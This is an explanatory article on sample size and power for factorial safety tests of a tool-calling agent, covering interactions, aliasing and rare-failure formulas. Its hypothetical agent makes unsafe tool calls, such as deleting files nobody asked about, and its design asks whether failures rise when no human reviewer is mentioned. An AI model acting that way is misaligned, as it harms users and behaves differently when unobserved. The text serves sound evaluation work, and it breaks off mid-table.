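# Sample size and statistical power for factorial experiments with rare binary safety failures

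## What a factorial experiment on rare failures measures

A factorial experiment varies several features of a system at once, in planned combinations, to find out which ones change the outcome and by how much. Ronald Fisher championed the method for agricultural field trials in the 1920s. Engineers, clinical researchers and psychologists adopted it later, and people who test the safety of AI systems now use it too. Many settings of an AI system might affect its safety, including the instructions it receives, the tools it can call and the supervision its operators announce, and testing them one at a time is slow.

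Each run in a safety test either contains a failure or does not, and a system fit for use rarely fails. If 1% of runs fail, a thousand runs contain about ten failures, and most of what the experimenter can learn comes from those ten.

Suppose a developer tests an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. The agent makes an unsafe tool call, such as deleting files the user never mentioned, in 1% of its tasks on average. The developer suspects that seven features of the set-up affect this rate. Each feature is a factor, and the two values it takes in the experiment are its levels, coded as −1 and +1.

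| Factor | Level −1 | Level +1 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Operator instruction | forbids unsafe calls | silent on unsafe calls |
| B. Tool access | read only | read and write |
| C. Retrieval (search over documents) | off | on |
| D. Memory of earlier tasks | off | on |
| E. Stated oversight | prompt mentions a human reviewer | no mention |
| F. Goal conflict | absent | present |
| G. Filler text | none | several pages of irrelevant text |

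A configuration is one choice of level for each factor, so seven two-level factors give 2⁷ = 128 configurations. A sample is one task that the agent attempts in one configuration. The failure rate is the probability that a sample is a failure.

Operator instruction is a strong candidate. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that call tools, replacing an ethical prompt with a neutral one multiplied the odds of a violation by about 11 across 27 models. Three other models produced no harmful outcomes. The developer is considering a smaller effect, a doubling of the failure rate from 0.67% to 1.33%. Filler text is also on the list because nobody expects it to matter, so a large apparent effect would suggest that something is wrong with the experiment.

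### Main effects and interactions

Two of the seven factors are enough to show what the experiment estimates. Take operator instruction and goal conflict, and suppose that 1,500 samples in each of their four combinations yield these failures:

| | No goal conflict | Goal conflict | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls forbidden | 6 (0.40%) | 14 (0.93%) | 20 of 3,000 (0.67%) |
| Instruction silent | 12 (0.80%) | 28 (1.87%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.33%) |

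A silent instruction adds 0.40 percentage points to the failure rate when there is no goal conflict and 0.93 points when there is one. These are simple effects, each measured at one level of the other factor. The main effect of operator instruction is their average, 0.67 points, which is also the difference between the two totals on the right.

The two simple effects differ by 0.53 points. This difference is the two-factor interaction, which measures how much one factor's effect depends on the level of the other. Textbooks usually halve it, here to 0.27 points, as does the review *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026). Other researchers report the full difference, so anyone comparing interactions across papers has to check which version each paper uses.

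Whether operator instruction and goal conflict interact depends on how one measures the effect. The rate difference subtracts one failure rate from the other, while the rate ratio divides them. In the table, the ratio is exactly 2 in both columns (12 failures against 6, and 28 against 14), so the factors do not interact on that scale. They do interact on the difference scale, because the gap is 6 failures in one column and 14 in the other. Both measures are valid. The difference matters for planning for incidents, since the silent instruction adds more of them where goals conflict. The ratio is probably better for applying the finding to a system with another base rate.

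A third measure is the odds ratio, which compares odds, where the odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. Logistic regression, the usual model for pass/fail data, naturally produces odds ratios. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) applies this model to factors with the same −1 and +1 coding. When failures are rare, the odds almost equal the failure rate, so the developer's doubling of the failure rate has an odds ratio of 2.01.

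The rate ratio and the odds ratio differ more when failures are more common. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, scored 1,272 conversations with 14 language models. Responses were unsafe in 14.4% of conversations where the user's framing went against the medical evidence and 5.1% of those where it agreed. The rate difference is 9.3 percentage points, the rate ratio is 2.8 and the odds ratio is 3.14.

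Their study also shows how badly a main effect can mislead on its own. It had three factors: single or multi-turn conversation, established or alternative treatment, and positive or negative wording. For alternative treatments, positive wording raised the unsafe rate from 1.6% to 15.4%. For established treatments, the rate was lower with positive wording (8.7%) than with negative wording (13.4%). Averaged over the two kinds of treatment, positive wording adds about 4.6 points, which doesn't describe its effect for either kind. The comparison that Kouzy and colleagues put first, between framing against the evidence and framing in line with it, is the interaction between treatment and wording.

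### How little one sample tells

Statisticians treat a pass/fail sample as a draw that equals 1 (a failure) with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its variance is p(1 − p). At p = 1%, the variance is 0.0099 and the standard deviation, its square root, is almost 0.1, about ten times the rate the developer wants to estimate. At p = 50%, the standard deviation equals the rate. Rare failures therefore take many samples to measure, because the variation in each sample is large relative to the effect, even though it is small in absolute terms.

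Averaging over more samples reduces noise, because the observed failure rate among n independent samples has variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true failure rate. With 3,500 samples on each side of a comparison between true failure rates of 0.67% and 1.33%, the expected counts are 23 and 47 failures, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points.

The developer still needs a rule for deciding whether a difference is real. The significance level is the probability of declaring an effect under that rule when none exists. At the usual 5% level, using a two-sided test to allow for an effect in either direction, the estimate must be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Here that is 0.47 points, or a gap of about 17 failures between the two sides.

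Power is the probability that the experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The true difference of 0.67 points is above the threshold of 0.47, but with a standard error of 0.24, the estimate will fall below the threshold by chance about one time in five. So 3,500 samples per side give 80% power. Detecting a doubling from 33% to 67% with the same power takes only about 30 samples per side.

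### Sixteen configurations out of 128

The developer could run all 128 configurations, a full factorial. Spreading 7,000 samples over them leaves about 55 for each, but this doesn't reduce the precision of the main effects, because each main effect still compares one half of all the samples with the other half. The difficulty is the labour of building each configuration, checking that its tools and memory work as intended, and keeping it stable. If the factors are only lines of text in a prompt, the full factorial may be practical. Otherwise, a fractional factorial design, which runs a chosen subset of the configurations that still separates the effects of most interest, avoids most of this labour.

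The notation 2⁷⁻³ stands for seven two-level factors in 2⁴ = 16 configurations, an eighth of the full set. The classic account of such designs is by Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*. Their recipe begins with all 16 combinations of the first four factors. Each remaining factor then takes its sign from the product of three of those four. One choice is E = ABC, F = BCD and G = ACD:

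| Configuration | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | + | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − | + |
| 8 | + | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| 9 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + |
| 10 | + | − | − | + | + | + | − |
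| 11 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| 12 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 13 | − | − | + | + | + | − | − |
| 14 | + | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 15 | − | + | + | + | − | + | − |
| 16 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Every column has eight plus signs and eight minus signs. Among the eight configurations with A at plus, B is at plus in four and at minus in four, and the same holds for any other pair of columns. The main effects of the other six factors therefore cancel when the developer compares the two halves of column A.

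With about 438 samples in each configuration and 7,000 in total, every factor has 3,500 samples at each level. Each of the seven comparisons uses all 7,000 samples, including the 70 or so failures, grouped by a different factor. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) describes a depression trial with this kind of design that assigns 767 adults to 32 of the 128 possible combinations of seven online therapy components. To evaluate one component, concreteness training, the researchers compare the 16 combinations that include it with the 16 that do not, so the comparison uses data from all participants.

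A design with 16 configurations should not be read as a comparison of 16 alternatives, and the protocol *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder* warns against reading its own 16 conditions that way. In the developer's experiment, such a comparison could not reliably rank the configurations, because each is expected to produce only four or five failures, and one with two failures may be no safer than one with seven.

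The alternative is to change one factor at a time. The developer picks a baseline, changes each of the seven factors in turn, and compares each changed condition with the baseline. With 3,500 samples in each of the 8 conditions, this takes 28,000 samples, four times the factorial's total, because every sample outside the baseline informs only one comparison. Giving the baseline a larger share reduces the total a little, but it stays well over twice the factorial's 7,000. Seven separate experiments, each with its own control group, would need 49,000. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* compares a fractional factorial with separate experiments for five factors and gives 512 participants for the factorial and 2,560 for the five experiments.

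Changing one factor at a time also measures only simple effects at the baseline, meaning the effect of each factor while the others stay at their baseline levels. Watkins and Newbold give the example of a well-known depression study in which all three treatment arms included behavioural activation, a technique for building up rewarding activities. The study could show what other components added to behavioural activation, but not what they, or behavioural activation itself, did in general. Similarly, if the developer's baseline had read-only tools, the experiment would not measure how a lax operator instruction affects an agent with write access.

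*When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* ties the efficiency of a factorial design to an assumption of no substantial interaction, since an average over very different simple effects takes few samples to estimate but is of little use. According to *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, a trial generally cannot serve well both to test factors efficiently and to detect interactions, because interactions need larger samples. In the two-by-two table above, half of the 0.27-point interaction has the same standard error as a main effect but is only 40% of the size of the instruction's main effect. Detecting the interaction with 80% power would therefore take about six times as many samples, or about 44,000.

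### Aliasing and resolution

Some interactions are too small to detect, and running only 16 of the 128 configurations also makes some effects impossible to separate. Two effects are aliases if they have the same pattern of plus and minus signs across the chosen configurations, in which case we can estimate only their sum from the data.

The aliases follow from the rules used to build the design. E = ABC means that the product ABCE is plus in every configuration. Box and Hunter write this as I = ABCE, where I is a column of plus signs and ABCE is a generator of the design. Any letter times itself gives I, so multiplying both sides by AB gives AB = CE. The interaction of operator instruction with tool access therefore shares a column with the interaction of retrieval with stated oversight. The other generators, BCDF and ACDG, add FG, so the full alias is AB = CE = FG. In configuration 2, for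 example, A and B have opposite signs, as do C and E, and F and G.

If that column shows a large effect, the developer has to judge which interaction caused it. FG pairs goal conflict with filler text, which probably does nothing, so the developer may discount that interaction. Choosing between AB and CE is harder. It helps to list the interactions that seem plausible before assigning letters to factors, so that no two of those interactions are in the same group.

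A design's resolution describes how serious its aliasing is, and Box and Hunter distinguish three grades that matter in practice. At resolution III, main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are free of two-factor interactions, but two-factor interactions are aliased with one another. At resolution V, main effects and two-factor interactions are aliased only with interactions of three or more factors. The numeral is the number of letters in the shortest product of factors that is plus in every configuration. In the developer's 16 configurations, every such product has four letters, so the design is resolution IV. No design with 16 configurations and seven factors can reach resolution V, because 16 numbers are too few to estimate 29 unknowns (one average, 7 main effects and 21 two-factor interactions).

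Box and Hunter describe a case at a chemical plant that shows why a design's resolution matters. Filtration took far too long, so the staff tested seven possible causes in eight runs, a resolution III design. Three changes seemed to shorten filtration: a different water supply by 10.9 minutes, a higher temperature by 16.6 and slower addition of caustic soda by 22.8. The staff then ran the same eight combinations with every sign reversed. Together, the sixteen runs formed a resolution IV design, in which the estimated main effect of temperature fell to 0.4 minutes. The apparent temperature effect was most likely an interaction between water supply and the rate of adding caustic soda. In further runs, changing only those two factors cut filtration to around forty minutes.

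Collecting more samples does not separate aliased effects. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the training of a small language model in 16 of 32 configurations, a resolution V design, and ran each configuration with two random seeds. The repetition made the estimates more precise and revealed effects that had looked like noise. But every two-factor interaction was still aliased with a three-factor interaction, and Sengupta notes that a small estimate could even be the sum of two large effects of opposite sign.

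A resolution IV design relies on interactions among three or more factors being negligible. Box and Hunter defend this assumption for cases where the response varies smoothly or the levels resemble each other, and they advise checking it as evidence comes in. It may not hold for rare safety failures. Suppose that the agent makes unsafe calls only when the instruction is silent, the tools can write and retrieval is on, and that 8% of samples fail under those conditions. The overall failure rate is still 1%. All the failures fall in configurations 8 and 16 of the table, the only two with A, B and C at plus, and both also have E at plus. Silence about oversight therefore appears to raise the failure rate from 0% to 2%, as much as each of the three real causes does. Increasing the sample from seven thousand to seven million would not correct this error, but testing one extra configuration, with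 A, B and C at plus and E at minus, would reveal it.

### Two factorial studies of language models

A recent experiment on tool calls provides some data on how large such higher interactions are in language models. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied what makes a model call a web tool in response to a harmful request. They split each request into a harmful topic, a requested operation (such as explaining how to produce something) and a detail that makes the request more specific. In a full 2×2×2 design, each part was either kept in its original form or made neutral or left out. Each of seven open models received 1,176 requests, made up of 147 harmful behaviours in 8 versions each.

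Averaged over the models, the harmful operation cut the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points, the topic by 8 and the specific detail by 7. The eight separate rates show that these effects depended on each other. The harmful topic lowered the rate by only 1.6 points when the operation was neutral, but by about 15 when the operation was also harmful. Most of that 15-point drop came from requests that also included the specific detail. The models called the tool on 48.8% of requests with all three parts, against 86.3% of requests with none. The three-factor interaction, calculated with Box and Hunter's formula, is 3.5 points, half the main effect of the specific detail. If a fourth factor had been assigned to that interaction's column, as factor E is in the developer's design, its estimated effect would have included all 3.5 points.

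This is one study, and it averages over models in which the effect of the operation ranges from a 40-point drop to a 6-point rise. Still, it is a reason not to assume that three-factor interactions are negligible. Its modest sample of 1,176 requests was enough because tool calls were common. At a failure rate of 1%, a sample of that size would contain about 12 failures.

In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) tested a much smaller share of the possible configurations. They screened 15 components of a prompt, such as an instruction to think step by step or to define variables first. Because long lists of instructions can confuse a model, they put exactly three components in each prompt. That rule excludes the standard fractional designs, which need each component to be present in half of the configurations, so they used a computer to search for subsets in which each component, and each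 pair of components, appeared about equally often. Each subset had 21 of the 455 possible prompts, and a small open model answered the same 200 school mathematics problems with every prompt.

The experiment measured accuracy, not safety. The better designs all showed that two components, setting up equations and drawing a table, lowered accuracy, and results on fresh problems confirmed this. Helpful components were much harder to identify. The model already solved about 83% of the problems without any of the 15 components, and the best three-component prompt from any design raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on fresh problems, with a standard error of 1.6.

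The plan would not work for the developer's agent without changes. With 200 samples per configuration and a failure rate of 1%, each configuration would produce two failures on average, and about one in seven would produce none. All 21 configurations together would produce about 42. Because each component is present in only a fifth of the prompts, the experiment would be more likely to miss a doubling of the failure rate than to detect it.

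## Calculating how many samples are needed

A sample-size calculation for the developer's experiment has five inputs: the average failure rate, the smallest effect worth detecting, the significance level, the power and the number of effects under test. The significance level is usually set at 5% and the power at 80%. The developer has to determine the other three, and the failure rate is the hardest because nobody knows it well before the experiment.

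*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the sample size from a pilot and then adding a margin. When failures are rare, the margin has to be very wide. Suppose a pilot of 300 samples produces three failures. The estimated failure rate is 1%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so it could be anywhere from 2,400 to 34,000. It is safer to plan for a rate near the low end of the interval, or to keep sampling until a fixed number of failures has appeared (inverse sampling).

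Choosing the smallest effect worth detecting requires a judgement about its consequences. If the agent carries out 100,000 tasks a month, a rise in the failure rate from 0.67% to 1.33% adds about 670 unsafe calls a month, which the developer would want to know about. A rise from 1% to 1.05% adds 50, and detecting it would take about 1.3 million samples.

### The formula for a main effect

A main effect compares two halves of the data, with n samples in each. If the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the estimated difference has variance [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n, and its standard error is the square root of that.

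The estimate varies around the true difference. For it to clear the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors 80% of the time, the true difference must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true difference must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

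n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 is the square of 2.80, before rounding. For 90% power it rises to 10.5.

In the running example, the bracket is 0.00662 + 0.01316 = 0.01978 and the squared difference is 0.0000444. So n is about 3,490 per side, or 6,990 in total, which is 437 samples in each of the 16 configurations. In round numbers, the developer needs 7,000 samples, 440 per configuration. The same doubling at lower failure rates costs far more:

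| Average failure rate | Rates compared | Samples per configuration | Total samples | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67% and 1.33% | 437 | 6,990 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 0.067% and 0.133% | 4,410 | 70,600 | 71 |
| 0.01% | 0.0067% and 0.0133% | 44,100 | 706,000 | 71 |

The formula does not include the number of configurations, and the effects of the other six factors hardly affect the required sample size. When failures are rare, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the variance depends on the average failure rate in each half and not on how the failures are spread over its configurations.

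More common outcomes require far fewer samples. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an example with a 5% baseline, the rate at which an automated safety judge changes its verdict on a plain rerun. Detecting a rise to 10% takes 185 items. The same formula gives about 980 items for a rise from 1% to 2%. The developer needs more than that because the formula assumes the baseline is known. When both rates have to be estimated from data, distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 samples for each rate.

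### Counting failures instead of samples

The last column of the table barely changes. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 70 failures, however many samples are needed to collect them. The reason is clear when we compare failure rates by their ratio instead of their difference.

When failures are rare, the number of failures on one side of the comparison varies almost like a Poisson count, the standard model for rare independent events. The logarithm of such a count has a variance of about one divided by the expected count. The rate ratio R is one count divided by the other, since both sides have the same number of samples, so its logarithm has variance 1/m₁ + 1/m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the expected failures on the two sides. The number of samples has dropped out. Setting ln R equal to 2.80 standard errors, with m₂ = R × m₁, gives the total number of failures required:

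M = 7.85 × (1 + R)² / [R × (ln R)²]

| Rate ratio | Failures needed | Samples at 1% | Samples at 0.1% | Samples at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 638 | 64,000 | 640,000 | 6.4 million |
| 1.5 | 199 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 2 | 74 | 7,400 | 74,000 | 740,000 |
| 3 | 35 | 3,500 | 35,000 | 350,000 |

Detecting a doubling requires 74 failures on this scale and 70 on the difference scale. Both figures are approximate, and the gap between them is a fair indication of how far to trust any closed-form formula here.

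*Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) argues that the problem for regression is a small number of events rather than a low event rate. At a rate of 2%, Allison considers 20 events in 1,000 cases a problem, 200 in 10,000 possibly acceptable and 2,000 in 100,000 plenty. Rarer failures still require more runs, because the number of labelled runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate, as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes.

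If the true failure rate is lower than the developer guessed, the experiment will have less power than planned because it will yield fewer failures. For example, if the developer plans for an average rate of 1% and runs 7,000 samples, but the true average is 0.5%, the experiment will yield about 35 failures. Its power to detect a doubling of the failure rate will then be about 50%.

### Why interactions cost about four times as much

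Suppose a silent operator instruction doubles the failure rate when the agent's goals conflict and has no effect on it when they agree. The rate ratios are then 2 and 1, and the interaction on the ratio scale is the first divided by the second, which is 2.

Estimating the interaction takes four counts instead of two. If M failures fall roughly evenly on either side of a main effect, each side has M/2 and the variance of the log ratio is 2/M + 2/M = 4/M. The interaction splits the same failures into four groups of M/4. Each group adds 4/M to the variance, for a total of 16/M. The effect to detect is ln 2 in both cases, so the interaction needs four times as many failures. In the example, the expected counts in the four groups are in the proportions 1 : 1 : 1 : 2. With those proportions, the interaction requires 286 failures, or about 28,600 samples at an average failure rate of 1%.

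*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* halves the interaction, which leads to the same sample size because halving an effect without changing its standard error quadruples the sample needed.

Detecting an interaction as strong as the main effect takes four times as many failures as detecting the main effect. Weaker interactions are probably more common, and they require even more. If the ratio of ratios is 1.41 instead of 2, which is half as large on the log scale, the requirement rises to about 1,050 failures. An experiment of 7,000 samples would detect the stronger interaction only about 28% of the time, so a finding of "no significant interaction" from it is very weak evidence that there is no interaction.

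### The arcsine formula and the rule of five

The variance of a proportion changes with the proportion itself, which complicates the formula for a main effect. The statisticians Søren Bisgaard and Howard Fuller avoided this in a 1995 formula for two-level designs with binary outcomes. They took the arcsine of the square root of each proportion, a transformation that gives a variance of about 1/(4n) whatever the true rate. The number of samples per configuration is then:

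n = 7.85 / (N × δ²)

Here N is the number of configurations and δ is arcsin√p₂ − arcsin√p₁, in radians. For the developer, δ is 0.1157 − 0.0817 = 0.0340, so n is 7.85/(16 × 0.0340²), or about 425 per configuration. The total of 6,800 is close to the 6,990 from the two-proportion formula.

Like the other formulas, this one relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when counts are very small. A common safeguard is the rule of five, which requires at least five expected failures and five expected non-failures in a group. This rule can greatly increase the sample size needed.

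Suppose an experiment with four factors in 16 configurations (a 2⁴ design) should detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 30% with 90% power. The arcsine-transformed rates differ by 0.258, so the formula gives 10.5/(16 × 0.258²) = 9.9 samples per configuration. At a failure rate of 10%, the rule of expecting five failures requires 50 samples per configuration, about five times as many.

The normal approximation only has to hold for the counts used in the test. The test of a main effect uses the pooled counts in the two halves of the data, where the developer expects 23 and 47 failures, so there is little reason to apply the rule to each configuration separately. Doing so would require 750 samples wherever the failure rate is 0.67%, or 12,000 in total. The 2⁴ example also satisfies the rule in each half of the data with 10 samples per configuration, since each half has 80 samples and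 the expected failures are 8 and 24.

The rule of five matters more when the analysis treats each configuration separately. If the developer transforms each configuration's proportion and then averages them, small counts distort every term. With four expected failures, the variance of the transformed proportion is about 22% larger than the formula assumes. Claims about a single configuration also need more data. If one configuration has no failures in 438 samples, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 0.68%, which is no lower than the rate the developer expects at the safer level of an important factor. The rule should therefore apply to the groups the analysis compares, which for main effects are the two pooled halves.

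*Sample size determination for 2k-r experiments with a binomial response* (Gonzalez-Davila, Ginebra and Dorta-Guerra, 2008) derives closed formulas for fractional two-level designs by treating the test as one for a normal mean. It then compares the results with exact sample sizes computed from the binomial distribution. This comparison is worth making whenever the expected count on one side of a contrast is below ten.

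### Formulas for logistic regression

The developer will probably analyse the results with logistic regression, and several formulas give the sample size for that model. Whittemore published the classic one in 1981 for outcomes with small probabilities. Shieh (2001), in *Sample size calculations for logistic and Poisson regression models*, restates it and proposes a correction. For one factor that splits the samples evenly, Whittemore's formula reduces to:

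N = [1.96 × 2 + 0.84 × √(2 + 2/OR)]² / [odds₁ × (ln OR)²]

N is now the total number of samples, OR is the odds ratio, and odds₁ is the odds of failure at the safer level. With odds₁ = 0.00671 and OR = 2.01, N is about 8,800, and Whittemore's small adjustment raises it to 8,900.

That is well above 7,000, and Shieh explains why. The term with 1.96 is for the case where the factor has no effect. Whittemore's formula assumes that every sample would then fail at the safer level's rate, 0.67%. But fitting a model without the factor would give the average rate, 1%. The higher rate means more failures and a smaller variance, so using it lowers the total to about 6,600.

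Shieh checked both versions by simulating experiments with an average failure rate of 5%, an odds ratio of 2 and an evenly split factor. For 90% power, Whittemore's formula requires 2,405 samples and Shieh's requires 1,739. In 5,000 simulated experiments with 1,739 samples each, the test detected the effect 88% of the time, compared with the 77% predicted by Whittemore's formula. So Whittemore's formula substantially overestimates the number of samples needed and Shieh's slightly underestimates it, at least at a 5% failure rate. Shieh also found larger errors when the levels of a factor had very unequal numbers of samples.

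A more general method comes from Cochran, Yuan and Rathouz (2026), in *General measures of effect size to calculate power and sample size*. It covers Wald tests, which divide an estimate by its standard error, in any generalized linear model, the family that includes logistic and Poisson regression. It can also test several predictors jointly, such as a factor together with its interactions. For one evenly split factor in a logistic regression, it simplifies to:

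N = 7.85 × 4 / [p̄(1 − p̄) × (ln OR)²]

With an average failure rate p̄ of 1%, the total is about 6,500, the lowest so far. To stay simple, the formula gives every sample the same weight, calculated at the average failure rate, although samples at the riskier level carry about twice as much information as those at the safer level. Without this approximation, the quantity that determines power is 11% smaller in the developer's case. Cochran and colleagues tabulate how such shortfalls affect power. When the target is 80%, a 10% shortfall lowers power by 4.3 percentage points and a 15% shortfall lowers it by 6.7, so 6,500 samples would give the developer about 75%.

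| Method | Total samples | Samples per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two proportions | 6,990 | 437 |
| Log rate ratio | 7,350 | 459 |
| Arcsine | 6,800 | 425 |
| Whittemore, with adjustment | 8,900 | 558 |
| Shieh | 6,600 | 411 |
| Cochran and colleagues | 6,500 | 405 |

All the results except Whittemore's are within about 13% of one another. The uncertainty about the failure rate is many times larger, so it isn't worth spending long on choosing a formula. A figure of 7,000 to 7,500 is reasonable, and a simulation of the planned analysis can refine it.

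All these totals assume equal numbers of samples in every configuration, but researchers disagree about whether that assumption suits binary outcomes. *Two-level experiments for binary response data* (Dorta-Guerra, González-Dávila and Ginebra, 2008) concludes that factorial experiments should not be used for screening when the outcome is binary. With normally distributed outcomes, a balanced experiment is the most informative for its size, and its information does not depend on the factor settings around which it is centred. Dorta-Guerra and colleagues point out that neither property holds for binary outcomes, because the information in each sample depends on the failure rate.

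Their premise is right, but the conclusion seems too strong for the developer's purpose. In *Optimal Designs for Two-Level Factorial Experiments with Binary Response*, Mandal, Yang and Majumdar (2010) compared equal allocation with the best possible allocation, mainly for two factors, and found equal allocation highly efficient in general. They also proved that it has a maximin property for any number of two-level factors, meaning it protects against the worst case. This protection is valuable because the best allocation depends on failure rates that the developer doesn't yet know.

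### A formula based on random assignment

The formulas above treat samples as independent draws from a larger population. In *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response*, Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025) instead treat the units in the experiment as fixed. They assume only that the experimenter assigns units to configurations at random, so the randomness comes from the assignment. Each unit has one potential outcome per configuration, and the experimenter sees just one of them.

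For J configurations, their estimate of the variance of any effect is 4/J² times the sum of each configuration's outcome variance divided by its number of units. The estimate is conservative because it omits a term that would reduce the variance if the effect differed from unit to unit. The experimenter can't measure that term because it depends on outcomes that are never observed together in the same unit. With the developer's failure rates, the formula gives 437 samples per configuration, the same as the two-proportion formula.

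Pashley and colleagues apply it to an experiment on access to lawyers. Libgober had emailed 96 California lawyers, posing as clients who said they had been wrongly accused of drunk driving. The three factors were the client's race (signalled by name), gender and income, and 12 lawyers received each of the eight combinations. The outcome was whether the lawyer replied.

Emails with names typical of white people had a reply rate 18.75 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 9.17 points. The same standard error applies to all seven effects, including the interactions, because Pashley and colleagues halve interactions as the textbooks do. If the true effect of race equals the estimate, an experiment of this size has a power of 0.53. The power is only 0.21 for the next largest effects, gender and the interaction of gender with income, both at 10.4 points.

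The figure of 0.53 probably exaggerates the true effect. Its p-value of 0.041 is just below the 5% threshold, and estimates that barely pass tend to be exaggerated because smaller estimated effects would not have passed. The developer should therefore base a plan on the smallest effect worth detecting, not on the effect found in a pilot.

Pashley and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting all three effects requires 768 lawyers. With that many, the power is almost 1 for race and 0.89 for each of the two smaller effects, so the chance of detecting all three is 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.8. In the developer's experiment, 7,000 samples give an 80% chance of detecting a given factor that doubles the failure rate. If three factors each double it, the chance of detecting all three is only about 51%, and raising that to 80% takes about 10,400 samples.

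The same method works for safety testing, but the sample size has to be recalculated because the failures are much rarer than the replies were. Reply rates in the eight groups ranged from 17% to 50% and averaged 28%. At a failure rate of 1%, 768 samples would contain about eight failures.

### Testing seven effects at once

With seven tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30% if no factor has an effect. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the developer's tests then uses a level of 0.71%, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.69 standard errors. The constant in the sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to (2.69 + 0.84)² = 12.5, so the experiment needs about 1.6 times as many samples, or 11,100 in total (690 per configuration). For the lawyer experiment, where Pashley and colleagues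 correct for seven effects, the required sample size rises from 768 to 1,152.

Pashley and colleagues, following Wu and Hamada's textbook, don't think the correction is worthwhile in a screening experiment, whose purpose is to pick out a few promising factors for further study. They argue that most effects in such an experiment are likely to be negligible, and correcting for all of them makes the real ones harder to find. In the lawyer experiment, the correction raises the p-value for race from 0.041 to 0.29.

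Suppose one of the developer's seven factors doubles the rate of unsafe calls and the other six have no effect. With 7,000 samples and no correction, the experiment detects the real factor 80% of the time and produces 0.3 false alarms on average. With the correction and the same sample size, the average number of false alarms falls to 0.04, but power falls to 54%.

Replication is another way to control false alarms. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) examines four factors and their pairwise interactions on five benchmarks, and applies no formal correction in its first phase. It treats the first results as hypotheses, and draws conclusions only from effects that appear again in both a second phase at full scale and a third phase with new models and data.

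This seems the better choice for a safety screen, provided the follow-up takes place, because a false alarm leads to another experiment while a missed hazard may reach users. If the developer intends to publish a list of harmful factors straight after the first experiment, the plan should include the correction and the extra 4,100 samples it requires. Holm's version of the correction, which tests the smallest p-value first and relaxes the threshold step by step, controls false alarms equally well and never has less power.

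### What a fixed budget can detect

Often the budget limits the sample size, and the developer has to calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect that the design can detect with the chosen power. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2024 example by Miller in which drawing more responses to each question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

At an average failure rate of 1%, the smallest rate ratio that the developer's 7,000 samples can detect is 2. Doubling the number of samples to 14,000 lowers this minimum to about 1.6, and 70,000 samples lower it to about 1.24. With 3,500 samples, the minimum rises to about 2.8. These figures assume independent samples, and clustering, such as several samples from the same prompt, raises all of them.

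An experiment that can detect small effects on common outcomes may still miss important effects on rare failures. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for influences on language models' decisions that the models don't mention, used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs in its final stage. The 52 biases it reports range from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and the smallest came from experiments with larger samples or less stringent corrections. A shift of 1.5 points is small for decisions that could go either way, but it would be larger than the entire failure rate of the developer's agent.

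Kaur (July 2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of each of eight widely used evaluation suites to detect a halving of the harm rate, from 1% to 0.5%, when run on two models. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a company that sells security testing and so has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of free public tests, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

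| Suite | Prompts per model | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

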